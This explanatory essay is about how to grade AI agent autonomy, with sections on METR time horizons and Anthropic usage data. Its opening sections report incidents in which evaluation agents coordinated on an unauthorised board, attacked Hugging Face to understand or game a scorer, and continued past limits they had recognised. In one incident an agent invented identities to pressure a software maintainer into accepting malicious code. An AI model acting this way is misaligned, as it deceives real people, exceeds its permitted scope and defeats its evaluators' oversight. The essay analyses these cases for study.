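In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. Each agent received software with a known weakness and had to show it could exploit that weakness. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it reached the goal in any other way. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone and without open access to the internet.

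METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what they did instead. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

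Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks, and they looked for a way to pass anyway. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

Early accounts focused on the search for answers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) commented in July that the incident showed how aggressively agents may pursue their assigned objectives, even by finding unintended routes to information. But METR's August report concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated by understanding the scorer, the software that would decide whether they had passed, rather than by stealing solutions. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and for about 60 this appeared to be the main motive. For about 30, the main motive appeared to be finding solutions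 or records of other agents' work. OpenAI's report puts more weight on the search for solutions but agrees that the attack was a by-product of trying to solve the evaluation.

METR inferred these motives from the reasoning that the agents wrote while working. It used other AI agents to do most of the reading, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The investigators didn't have time to check the motives carefully, so the percentages are rough. The evidence that the agents recognised a limit is better, because METR quotes several of them directly. One noted that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

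The guardrails failed in different ways. The agents got around the isolation. To measure what the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the filters and left out the standing instructions that its commercial products use. Its staff also missed a chance to intervene. On June 27, a monitoring tool flagged agents in an earlier run of the same evaluation. Staff traced the activity to an improvised message board but advised that there was no need to stop the run.

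In Frankfurt's example, Black doesn't intervene because Jones is already doing what Black wants. OpenAI's staff had a less innocent reason for not intervening, which was that they underestimated what they had seen. An outside observer can't tell the two cases apart, because the guardrail never fires in either.

### AISI's 122 runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour later that month. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

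In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Scientific American, AISI described this in its technical report as the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without being specifically instructed to.

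AISI concludes that the agent acted to complete its assigned task. But it is less clear than in the OpenAI case that the agent knowingly went beyond what it was allowed to do. AISI had given the agents open internet access, and their instructions did not forbid using it against outsiders or manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the intended scope. That mistake can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI is not certain when the agent understood that the people it contacted were real, and planned to have METR review the incident independently.

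### Whether the agents chose a new goal

In both incidents, agents had more operating independence than anyone had meant to grant. Some of OpenAI's agents worked for days, shared discoveries and assigned each other jobs while the people in charge didn't grasp what was happening. Time spent working without supervision can reflect independence that people gave an agent or independence that it took, but only the first kind is evidence that anybody trusted the agent.

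It is harder to decide whether the agents selected a goal. A courier, for example, has to deliver a parcel by noon without driving through the park. She is late, so she drives through it anyway. She is still delivering somebody else's parcel to somebody else's address, but she has decided that being on time matters more than the rule, and the sender might have preferred a late parcel.

ExploitGym's rule was more central to the task than the courier's rule was to the courier's job. ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit a particular weakness, so an agent that gets a pass in another way has not done the task. In effect, the agents replaced "exploit this weakness" with "get the scorer to record a pass". Like the coding agent's looser reading of "preserving", this counts as a limited form of goal selection.

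But the agents probably did not choose the new aim by weighing it against others. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that it had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received the reward. Such behaviour became more common as training went on. Pursuing a pass by any available means therefore looks like a trained habit that OpenAI never intended, like the game-playing program's habit of running past the coin to the end of the level.

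OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that the agents were not firmly committed to the new aim. When OpenAI ran the evaluation with the standing instructions and harness from its commercial products, the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. These results are preliminary, and the harness changed along with the instructions, but an agent determined to beat the scorer by any means should have been harder to deter.

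The best evidence for goal selection is METR's account of agents that risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that might help the others. One ended its run early with a very large budget left, reasoning that its own chance was probably close to zero anyway. It had adopted the goal of helping other agents pass, which nobody at OpenAI had asked it to do and which did nothing for its assigned task.

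The origin of that goal is uncertain. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate when it gives them a tool for doing so, and METR notes that agents may have treated messages from their peers as instructions. If so, the agent that gave up its run was following another agent's instructions. Other agents appear to have helped without being told to, which is harder to explain, but a general habit of cooperation could account for that too. Neither explanation requires a final goal that the agent worked out for itself.

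AISI's agent gives weaker evidence of goal selection. As far as AISI can tell, it was trying to solve the challenge throughout. It chose a means that its testers would have forbidden if they had thought of it, as the agents in AM-Bench did when their instructions left out the restrictions. This is a serious failure of judgement or of training, but the agent could have done it without ever reconsidering its goal.

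The AI agents that escaped their guardrails in July spent most of their new freedom trying to pass a test that people had set them, which suggests that guardrails were not what kept them from being autonomous. They also set limits for each other. When one agent considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, it first asked the others for consent. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate someone outside the evaluation. The first agent accepted the veto, but agents on the board continued hacking.

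Breaking a rule isn't good evidence of self-government, since a burglar who forces a lock governs himself no better than a neighbour who leaves it alone. METR found one agent that noticed the attack on Hugging Face, described it as malicious and decided not to take part. That refusal is at least as good a candidate for self-government as anything the 700 attackers did, though a trained aversion to hacking could have produced it just as easily.

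## Scales of autonomy and what they leave out

Most published scales of autonomy grade agents roughly by how little supervision they have, because they derive from scales that engineers designed for people operating machines. Such a scale would put the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face on the same level as the 700 that took part, since it had no more supervision than they did.

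### From undersea vehicles to driverless cars

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how people control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Its ten levels of automation describe how an operator and a computer can share a decision. In the best-known version, the computer offers no help at level 1. It suggests a complete set of actions at level 2, a few at level 3, and only one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the operator objects in time. From level 7 it acts before telling the operator. It always reports afterwards at level 7, reports only when asked at level 8, and decides for itself whether to report at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the operator altogether, though a person has still chosen what the vehicle is sent down to do.

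A single autonomy score can hide large differences between the stages of a job. An airliner's collision-avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft, identifies those that are too close and issues an instruction to climb or descend, but the pilots usually do the flying. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divide work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and grade each separately, from fully manual to fully automatic. The collision-avoidance system would score high on the first three and low on the last.

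SAE International, an engineering association, defines six levels of driving automation, from 0 to 5, in its J3016 standard. At level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but the driver has to stay engaged. At level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must take over when the car signals. A level 4 car needs no driver within its "operational design domain", which might be one part of a city in good weather. Only level 5 has no such boundary. A level 4 taxi may therefore drive without human help but be unable to operate outside its city.

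Engineers have long accepted limits like this. Stein and colleagues cite 2005 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, which calls a system fully autonomous if it is expected to accomplish its mission without human intervention "within a defined scope". By that definition, an agent confined to a sandbox can still be fully autonomous.

J3016 also leaves the choice of destination out of the driving task that its levels grade. A level 5 car that picked its own destinations would get the same grade as one that went where its passengers asked. The standard avoids the word "autonomous" for these vehicles, partly because they obey their users' commands and so don't govern themselves.

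### Five roles for the user

For AI agents, Feng and colleagues name each level after the role that the user plays:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when the user calls on it, and may suggest actions | Plans the work, and starts or approves every action |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan and the agent's work, and can take over at any point |
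| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, requests changes and can pause the agent, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves or refuses, and can specify beforehand which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Plans and carries out everything | Can read the logs and use an emergency off switch |

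They illustrate the levels with a user who wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release. At level 1, the user decides to look for reports first and data later, while the agent suggests search terms. At level 2, the agent reads the reports and the user analyses the data. At level 3, the agent writes the plan itself but asks the user which parts of the literature to explore more deeply. At level 4, the agent picks a format for the report and asks the user only to confirm it. At level 5, the user makes the request and gets a finished report with figures.

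Feng and colleagues keep the request, the model, the tools and the computer the same at every level. This isolates the effect of supervision, but the choice of goal never varies either. Even a level 5 agent starts from someone else's goal, because they define the user as whoever made the request.

One of their examples of level 5 is Voyager, an agent that explores the video game Minecraft. Voyager keeps proposing its own next task, following its designers' general instruction to discover as much as possible. However, it is at level 5 because its user only watches, and it would still be at level 5 if the designers had written out every task in advance.

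The levels can also make two agents look more different than they are. Feng and colleagues imagine a level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a level 4 agent that can do so after a user clicks to approve. They point out that the risks are similar, since that click is the only difference between the two.

To find an agent's level, they suggest first running it on a set of tasks without help. If it fails, a user gives it level 4 help, such as approvals, and then gradually more help until it succeeds. This test doesn't quite match their definition of autonomy, which depends on how much user involvement the developer designed in. A weak agent that can't ask for help is at level 5 by design, but it would fail the first round.

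### Grading an agent from its code

Running an agent to see how independently it behaves can be expensive and sometimes dangerous. Stein and colleagues avoid this by reading the orchestration code, the part of the harness that connects the model to its tools, its user and other agents. They developed their method for AutoGen, a free framework for building agents, and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher:

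| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions (impact) | Conversation only | Ready-made tools for specific actions | Can run any code |
| Environment (impact) | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Container that protects the host computer | Access to the internet and the host computer |
| Orchestration (oversight) | Fixed sequence of interactions | Flexible, with a maximum number of rounds | No set end |
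| Human in the loop (oversight) | Always consults the user | Consults the user about when to stop | Never consults the user |
| Observability (oversight) | Explanations or a dashboard for users | Logs | No logs |

Much of the evidence consists of single settings. In AutoGen, for example, a developer can set the human input mode to "always", "terminate" or "never". An inspector can read this setting in seconds without giving the agent a task.

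Three researchers scored the autonomy of ten applications built with AutoGen. Eight could run any code, and seven never consulted their users after starting. GPT-Academic got the highest score for its actions and environment because it could run any code on the host computer, but the lowest for human involvement because it always consulted its user. A single average would have hidden the difference between these scores.

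The raters agreed fairly well overall, at 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers can add their own tools, which AutoGen's settings don't reveal. The human-input setting can also mislead, because the agent a user talks to may be running several others that never request human input. Feng and colleagues also object that code can't show what happens between a user and an agent. It shows that an approval step exists, but not whether anyone reads the requests.

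Stein and colleagues leave goal setting to future work and suspect that code inspection alone won't be enough to grade it. An agent usually receives its goal as text when the program runs. The same code can receive "fix the export button" or "find something worth doing", so someone reading only the code can't tell whether a person or the agent will choose the work.

### Profiles instead of a single scale

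Another option is to replace the single scale with a profile of several properties. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade four of them from 0 to 5. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much an agent can affect its surroundings. Its grade depends on both the agent's powers and where it uses them, so limited power over physical objects gets the same grade as complete control of a simulation. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple aim to balancing many difficult sub-goals, and generality ranges from a single task to everything the human mind can do.

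AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, so that scale alone doesn't distinguish a system that can only play a board game from one that can operate a computer. AlphaGo scores lower on the other three scales, with 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, compared with Claude's 3, 4 and 3. Waymo's driverless car is more autonomous than either, at 4, but less general than ChatGPT-3.5, which scores only 2 for autonomy.

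Goal selection appears at the top of the scale for goal complexity. An agent at grade 5 can generate its own goals without fixed bounds and interpret vague objectives, and it also meets the requirements of every lower grade. This placement is odd because an agent can choose its own goals even when they are simple. A curious robot that decides which block to push is choosing a goal, but it would get a low grade because pushing a block is simple. An agent that ran an enormous project to somebody else's specification could reach grade 4. Grade 5 also combines generating goals with interpreting vague requests, and coding agents already do the latter, well or badly. The grade describes what an agent can do, so it doesn't show who chose the goal of any particular job.

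In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) reject the single ladder. They treat an agent as a combination of a model, a harness, an environment and a delegator (the user or institution that supplies the objective and the authority to pursue it). A weak model with powerful credentials may therefore be able to do more than a strong model with no permission to act. Suppose a company gives its customer-service agent a better model, connects the agent to the payment system and then lets it issue refunds without approval. Each change could be described as "more autonomy", but the first makes the agent more competent, the second extends what its harness can reach, and the third gives it more authority.

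Zhu and Cai use three dimensions: delegated authority, persistence and how closely the agent's actions are coupled to the real world. Authority ranges from making recommendations to changing things directly. Persistence ranges from a single response to obligations that recur for months, and they distinguish an agent that keeps its memory from one that keeps its permissions. Lasting permissions carry an added risk. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that authority can become inappropriate without any change to the agent. For example, a new law could require a company to keep old customer records that its agent has standing permission to delete.

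A single grade isn't enough to describe the autonomy of laboratory systems. One system might plan new experiments but need a person to move the samples, while another might run an instrument around the clock on a fixed procedure. Zhu and Cai ask that reports on physical systems state separately who chooses the goal, who turns it into actions and who is responsible for the consequences. Their minimum standard for reporting on agents in general has no item for who chooses the goal, although it does include the prompts, which would often reveal this. In *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) similarly propose that software teams record an agent's purpose separately from its authority and divide the authority into tiers.

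A risk officer eventually has to decide how strictly to control an agent, which is harder with a profile than with a single level. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) reduces a profile to a single risk tier. It scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are and how sensitive its data is, and adds its level on Feng and colleagues' scale. A score of 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so that low scores elsewhere can't offset a serious danger.

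### One refactoring agent, three schemes

Suppose an engineer asks an agent one evening to refactor an overgrown billing program, which means reorganising its code without changing what it does. The agent must split the program into smaller parts by morning, with every existing test still passing. It can run any command, but only inside a container without internet access. It has a maximum number of rounds and keeps a log. It must ask before changing the format of stored invoices. The engineer can interrupt it or edit its work at any time, although she will be asleep. She will review the result before it goes live.

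On Feng and colleagues' scale, this is a level 4 agent because it involves the engineer only at a point she specified. The fit is imperfect because her power to edit the work and take over belongs to level 2, and if the agent never needs to change the invoice format, its log will look like a level 5 agent's. The levels combine how much an agent involves its user with how much the user can do, and these can vary separately.

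Under code inspection, the agent scores higher for actions because it can run any code, and lower for environment because its container is restricted. It scores in the middle for the other three attributes, though its rule about invoices only roughly matches the middle description for human in the loop.

Some of the agent's scores under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme depend on interpretation. It gets 3 for autonomy if the invoice question is a critical decision that it leaves to the engineer, or 4 if the question is an exception to otherwise independent work. It gets about 2 for efficacy if an isolated copy of the code counts as a simulation, or 3 if the agent affects the real world through the engineer who publishes its work. It gets roughly 4 for goal complexity and, in this set-up, 2 for generality.

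Changing one feature of the agent at a time makes the differences between the schemes clearer:

| Change to the agent | Feng and colleagues | Stein and colleagues | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gets access to the internet and the live billing system | Still level 4 | Environment rises from lower to higher | Efficacy rises |
| It must get approval for every edit | Falls to level 1 or 2 | Human in the loop falls to lower | Autonomy falls |
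| It chooses which part of the company's software to improve | Still level 4 | No change | Goal complexity might rise to 5 |

All three schemes' ratings change when the agent has to get approval for every edit, but the schemes differ on the live billing system, where a mistake could charge thousands of customers twice. Feng and colleagues' level stays the same because they deliberately separate autonomy from the environment, so anyone using it to judge danger also needs other information.

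In the last row, the engineer says, "Spend the night on whatever would most improve our software." She has let the agent choose the goal, but its level doesn't change, because she is still the user and the agent still needs her approval for the same things. Its code doesn't change either, and its goal complexity might not reach 5, since one company's software is hardly unbounded.

Liu and colleagues' framework partly captures the change. One of its twelve dimensions is the scope of an agent's decisions, and that score could rise from 1 to 2 when the agent starts making decisions beyond its assigned task. The risk rating also depends on how people describe the agent's supervision. A Level 4 agent counts as medium risk, but an agent with no real-time oversight scores 3 for autonomy, which makes it high risk. The refactoring agent arguably fits both descriptions while the engineer is asleep.

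### Where goal selection belongs

Two of the broader schemes address goals explicitly, but neither has a separate dimension for who chooses them. An agent could do well on Lassiter and Bent's goal-directed behaviour dimension just by being good at achieving objectives that other people set. Zhu and Cai ask for a report to state in words who chooses the goal, but their three dimensions would describe both versions of the refactoring agent in the same way.

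Ferreira deliberately leaves out where an agent's goals come from. He calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over it. A driverless car at any SAE level isn't autonomous in this sense if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The refactoring agent isn't autonomous either, even on the night it chooses its own work, because the engineer can stop it. But an agent that got all its goals from a person could become autonomous once that person gave up all authority over it.

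It is reasonable for a safety scale to leave out goal selection. A car's risk of hitting a pedestrian doesn't depend on whether its passenger or its software chose the destination. Safety and goal selection are harder to separate for coding agents, because an agent that chooses its own work may start on something nobody has assessed for risk. The engineer who asked for a smaller billing program knew that invoices were involved, so she set a rule to protect their format. If the agent had chosen to rebuild the login system instead, that rule would not have helped.

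Recording who chose the goal alongside the level would be more accurate than adding goal selection as a sixth level above "observer", because an agent can choose its own work and still ask permission for every step. The two versions of the refactoring agent would then be "level 4, goal set by the engineer" and "level 4, goal chosen by the agent from the company's software".

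## Measuring how independently agents carry out work

A level on one of these scales describes how much supervision people have arranged for an agent, not how hard a job the agent could finish alone or how often people actually leave it alone. Researchers study an agent's ability with test tasks of known difficulty, and they study supervision through records of ordinary use. The results can seem contradictory. For example, by early 2026 the best agents could often complete software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, yet half of the turns in Claude Code ended within about 45 seconds.

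### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do alone. It is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times taken by those who succeeded. METR then connects a model to a harness, runs it six times on each task, and checks for runs in which the model cheated.

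The last step is to fit a curve. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it, METR uses logistic regression to predict the probability of success from the logarithm of the human time. The curve can be written as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the formula gives one half, whatever β is.

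Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours and β is 1. Its odds of success are then eight hours divided by the length of the task:

| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 8 to 1 | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 32 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This agent's 80% horizon is two hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real models show a similar gap. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% horizon of about 4 hours, while METR puts its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more.

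In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the AI critic Gary Marcus objects that 50% success is a very low bar and that a graph demanding only that does not address reliable performance at all. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a higher success rate, and by the formula, if the curve in the example held at high rates, the agent would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about five minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* recommends the 80% figure to anyone deciding how much work to hand over without review.

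The 80% figure isn't a separate measurement, though. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) points out that a curve with two parameters can't fit short and long tasks independently. If a new model solves more of the 32-hour tasks than an earlier model and just as many of the 2-hour ones, its fitted curve is flatter, and its 80% horizon can be lower even though it is no worse at any of the tasks.

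An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at how GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on another third, while its results on the rest varied from run to run. Repeated attempts would therefore turn some of its failures into successes but not others.

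### The latest values

These are METR's estimates for some well-known models, as reported by Metavert, by Anthropic and by Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*:

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | About 4 minutes | |
| o1 (December 2024) | About 40 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
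| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | At least 16 hours | |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR needs tasks both below and above a model's limit to locate it. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence of where its ability ends. When METR added Mythos Preview, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. The "at least 16 hours" figure therefore reflects the limits of the test as well as the model's ability.

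METR has since added longer tasks and published the results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relying on a report in The Information, that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and come from a changed set of tasks, so they should not simply be added to the table. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) adds that the new set includes more open-ended work, and that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

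The trend in METR's time horizons is more trustworthy than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed much more. Counting the people who failed a task, whom METR leaves out of its average, raised them by 28–47%. If the human times were all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

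The same proportional increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty climbs steadily beyond that. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold gains.

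### Difficulty, not running time

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, using human time as the unit. A 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work for 16 hours without help, as METR makes clear on its own page. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Anthropic blurred this distinction in its June essay on AI development when it wrote that METR had found Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours.

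Running time can also be long when the horizon is short. The proactive routine that checks a message channel for bug reports every hour could run for a month without meeting a task that would take a person more than ten minutes. METR deliberately excludes this kind of length. It counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task repeated, because people could divide the problems among themselves. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can make sense of.

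METR's tasks differ from ordinary office work, which is another point readers often miss. The professionals who set the human times get the same instructions as the agent and know nothing else about the project. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that someone already familiar with the work would probably be faster. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin criticizes METR's study using its own list of differences between the tasks and real work. None of the tasks in the original study involved dealing with other agents, and very few penalized mistakes. A program scored all of them, which METR admits tends to reduce the need for "sensible value judgments".

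Automatic scoring matters most for the meaning of autonomy. Before a run begins, METR has written the goal and has a program ready to check the result. An agent with a very long time horizon has therefore shown that it can choose methods and sub-goals through a difficult job, but not that it would have picked a job worth doing. The nightly build could have been one of METR's original tasks because a program could check its 45-minute target, whereas no program could have scored "Improve the product".

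Anthropic's training-code test has the same limitation. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, slightly less than a skilled person manages in a few hours, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative than either figure alone. Claude became much better at reaching the test's goal over that period, but the goal stayed the same and Claude had no more say in choosing it.

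METR's tests also leave out the people who normally work with an agent, so nobody answers its questions, stops it or rejects its plan. The time horizon doesn't measure how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. In its note on limitations, METR says this data would be needed to work out how much an AI with a given time horizon speeds up research.

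### How long agents run before they stop

Records of actual use do include people. For its February 2026 study, Anthropic timed turns in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working to when it stops because it has finished, asked a question or been interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Over several months, the median and nearly all the rest of the distribution barely changed.

The very longest turns were the exception. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has since fallen slightly. Anthropic suggests it fell because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and because people returning from holiday switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

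These turns got longer gradually and didn't jump when Anthropic released a new model. Anthropic infers that better models can't be the whole explanation, and that experienced users were also trusting Claude with more. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them.

Anthropic's own staff provide some evidence for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in during a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also compares, with a warning, METR's estimate that Opus 4.5 has a horizon of nearly five hours with the 99.9th percentile turn, which lasted about 42 minutes. This comparison is much weaker than it looks. An agent that works seven times faster than a person would need about 42 minutes for a task that takes a person five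 hours, so the two figures could describe the same performance.

Turn length is a flawed measure of independence because it depends on speed. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Opus 4.6 that produces output 2.5 times as quickly. If a 40-minute job was spent writing output, it might take 16 minutes in this mode, but the agent would be just as independent. Sub-agents working in parallel also shorten turns, even though more work is going on without a person.

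### Approvals, interruptions and questions

Anthropic also measured how often users intervened. People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for those who had reached 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

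Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves each command seldom needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets Claude work and steps in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the figures don't cover everyone's progress from beginner to expert. Someone who completes 750 sessions in a few months is an unusually heavy user and may have been more trusting from the start. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

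The approval figures are also hard to compare with later ones. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval unless the user changed the settings, so running it without approvals was a choice. Since August, when the automated classifier became the default for most subscribers, a session without manual approvals might only mean that the user kept the default settings.

Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of both kinds of stop by their cause:

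| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
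| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Most of these stops concern how to do the job. Only 13% of Claude's stops were about what the user meant, and 5% of the interruptions changed what the user wanted. In these sessions, Claude mostly kept to the goal the user had set, though Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to ask at the right moment.

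Outside Claude Code, Anthropic can see only individual tool calls by its customers' agents, not whole jobs. Claude labelled almost a million of these calls to produce Anthropic's figures of 80% with a safeguard and 73% with a human in the loop. Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

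The real share of actions with a human in the loop is probably below 73%. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's labels, Claude was nearly always right that nobody was involved, but it sometimes labelled an action as involving a person when it didn't, for example when an agent was moderating a message somebody had written. The labels can also miss human involvement, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see them. The percentages describe actions rather than agents, so an agent that makes a thousand tool calls counts a thousand times in the sample.

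### Who makes the decisions in a session

Turn lengths and approvals show how often a person was present, but not what the person decided. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people, from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI model listed every meaningful decision in each session and attributed it to either the user or Claude. It also classified each one as a planning decision (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or an execution decision (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).

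On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Anthropic summarises this as people deciding what to build and the agent deciding how to build it.

That leaves Claude with about 30% of the planning, but this doesn't mean that Claude chose 30% of the goals, because planning includes "which approach to take" to reach a goal that somebody has already set. In the nightly build, for instance, the classifier might have listed eight planning decisions. The engineer made five of them: to work on speed, to halve the time, to keep the same machines, to judge success by the average of three runs, and to allow the change to two tests. The agent made the other three when it decided to store the outside components, run several tests at once and spread out the slow ones. It would have done 38% of the planning without choosing any part of the final goal.

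The figure also doesn't distinguish choosing a goal from making smaller planning decisions. If a user types "improve the product" and Claude decides to spend the session on loading times, that decision sets the goal of the whole session. The classifier would count it as one planning decision, with the same weight as a choice between two ways of measuring speed. So 30% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on how much goal selection Claude does.

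It is difficult to attribute even a single decision to either the user or Claude. Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches, and a user who picks one of three makes the decision, but from options Claude selected. The decision that matters most for goal selection is which problem to work on, and people often make it before the session starts, so classifiers can't detect it.

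Anthropic also counted the actions Claude took after each prompt. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, though occasionally to more than 100. The average was about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

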